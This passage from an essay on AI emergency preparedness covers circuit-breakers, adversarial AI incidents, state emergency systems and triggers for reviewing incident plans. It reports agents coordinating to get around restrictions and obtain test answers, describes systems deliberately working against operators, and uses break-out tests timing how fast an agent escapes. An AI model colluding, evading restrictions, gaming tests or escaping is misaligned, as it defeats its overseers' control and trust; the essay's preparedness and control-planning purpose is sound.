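Most research on emergencies concerns governments and much larger disasters. Gruetzemacher deals with incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. He distinguishes accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to oversee, from adversarial cases, in which a system deliberately works against its operators. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. For adversarial cases, he wants people to authorise increasingly severe measures, up to shutting down power supplies.

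Circuit-breakers look useful at any scale, and Control Room is close to being one. But early in an incident, it may be hard to tell an accident from an adversary. In July, OpenAI's agents coordinated with each other and got around their restrictions, but they seem to have been trying to get the answers to a test. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that cases can overlap. A developer's plan should call for tripping the breaker first and classifying the incident later.

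He leaves detection and verification out of his framework, although they take up nearly all of OpenAI's planned hour. He lists other work that may help, including a detailed playbook from Apollo Research and preparedness proposals from RAND, an American research institute.

States already have emergency systems that a developer's plan could connect to. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites China's Emergency Response Law, which divides emergency work into preparedness, early warning, response and recovery. It also cites a September 2024 statement in which AI experts from several countries, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, called on governments to set up institutions for AI emergencies. A company's plan should state when it would hand decisions to such a body, and they should practise the handover together, because a first contact can go badly, as it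 did in the Medicare breach.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers criteria for judging the capacity to respond to AI emergencies, including an emergency plan that covers AI, coordination between agencies, exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and reviews after incidents. These make a useful checklist, but an authority could meet the exercise criterion with an exercise that went badly. A reviewer should also ask what failed and whether anyone fixed it.

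### What calls for a fresh review

The clearest reason to review the plan again is that an agent has gained new access. If it moves from a sealed network to the open internet, for example, staff will also need ways to contact outside victims. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that EU rules require OpenAI to revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. The same events should prompt a review of the incident-response plan.

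Crossing a capability threshold should also prompt a review, even if the developer has no plans to release the model. When OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended its monitoring from training and evaluations to all use of Astra with tools. The reviewer should then check whether the planned stop is still fast enough, and break-out tests can help with this. If the fastest agent in testing needs six hours to escape and reach a simulated victim, a 90-minute stop leaves a comfortable margin. If a later checkpoint needs only two hours, the margin shrinks to half an hour, and one unanswered page could use it up. The developer could set a rule in advance that the planned stop must take no more than half the fastest escape time. In this example, the developer would have to cut the stop to an hour or less before continuing training.

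Smaller changes can also matter, such as a reorganisation that moves the person with authority to stop a run, or a new cluster with different switches. The developer can usually handle these by repeating the affected part of the exercise.

If an exercise shows that a run can't be stopped, or that nobody is willing to order the stop, the developer should suspend the work that depends on that safeguard until a repeat exercise succeeds. Minor faults, such as a missing phone number, can wait a few days. The repeat should use a different scenario at a different hour, because staff who have just failed one exercise will be ready for the same one again.
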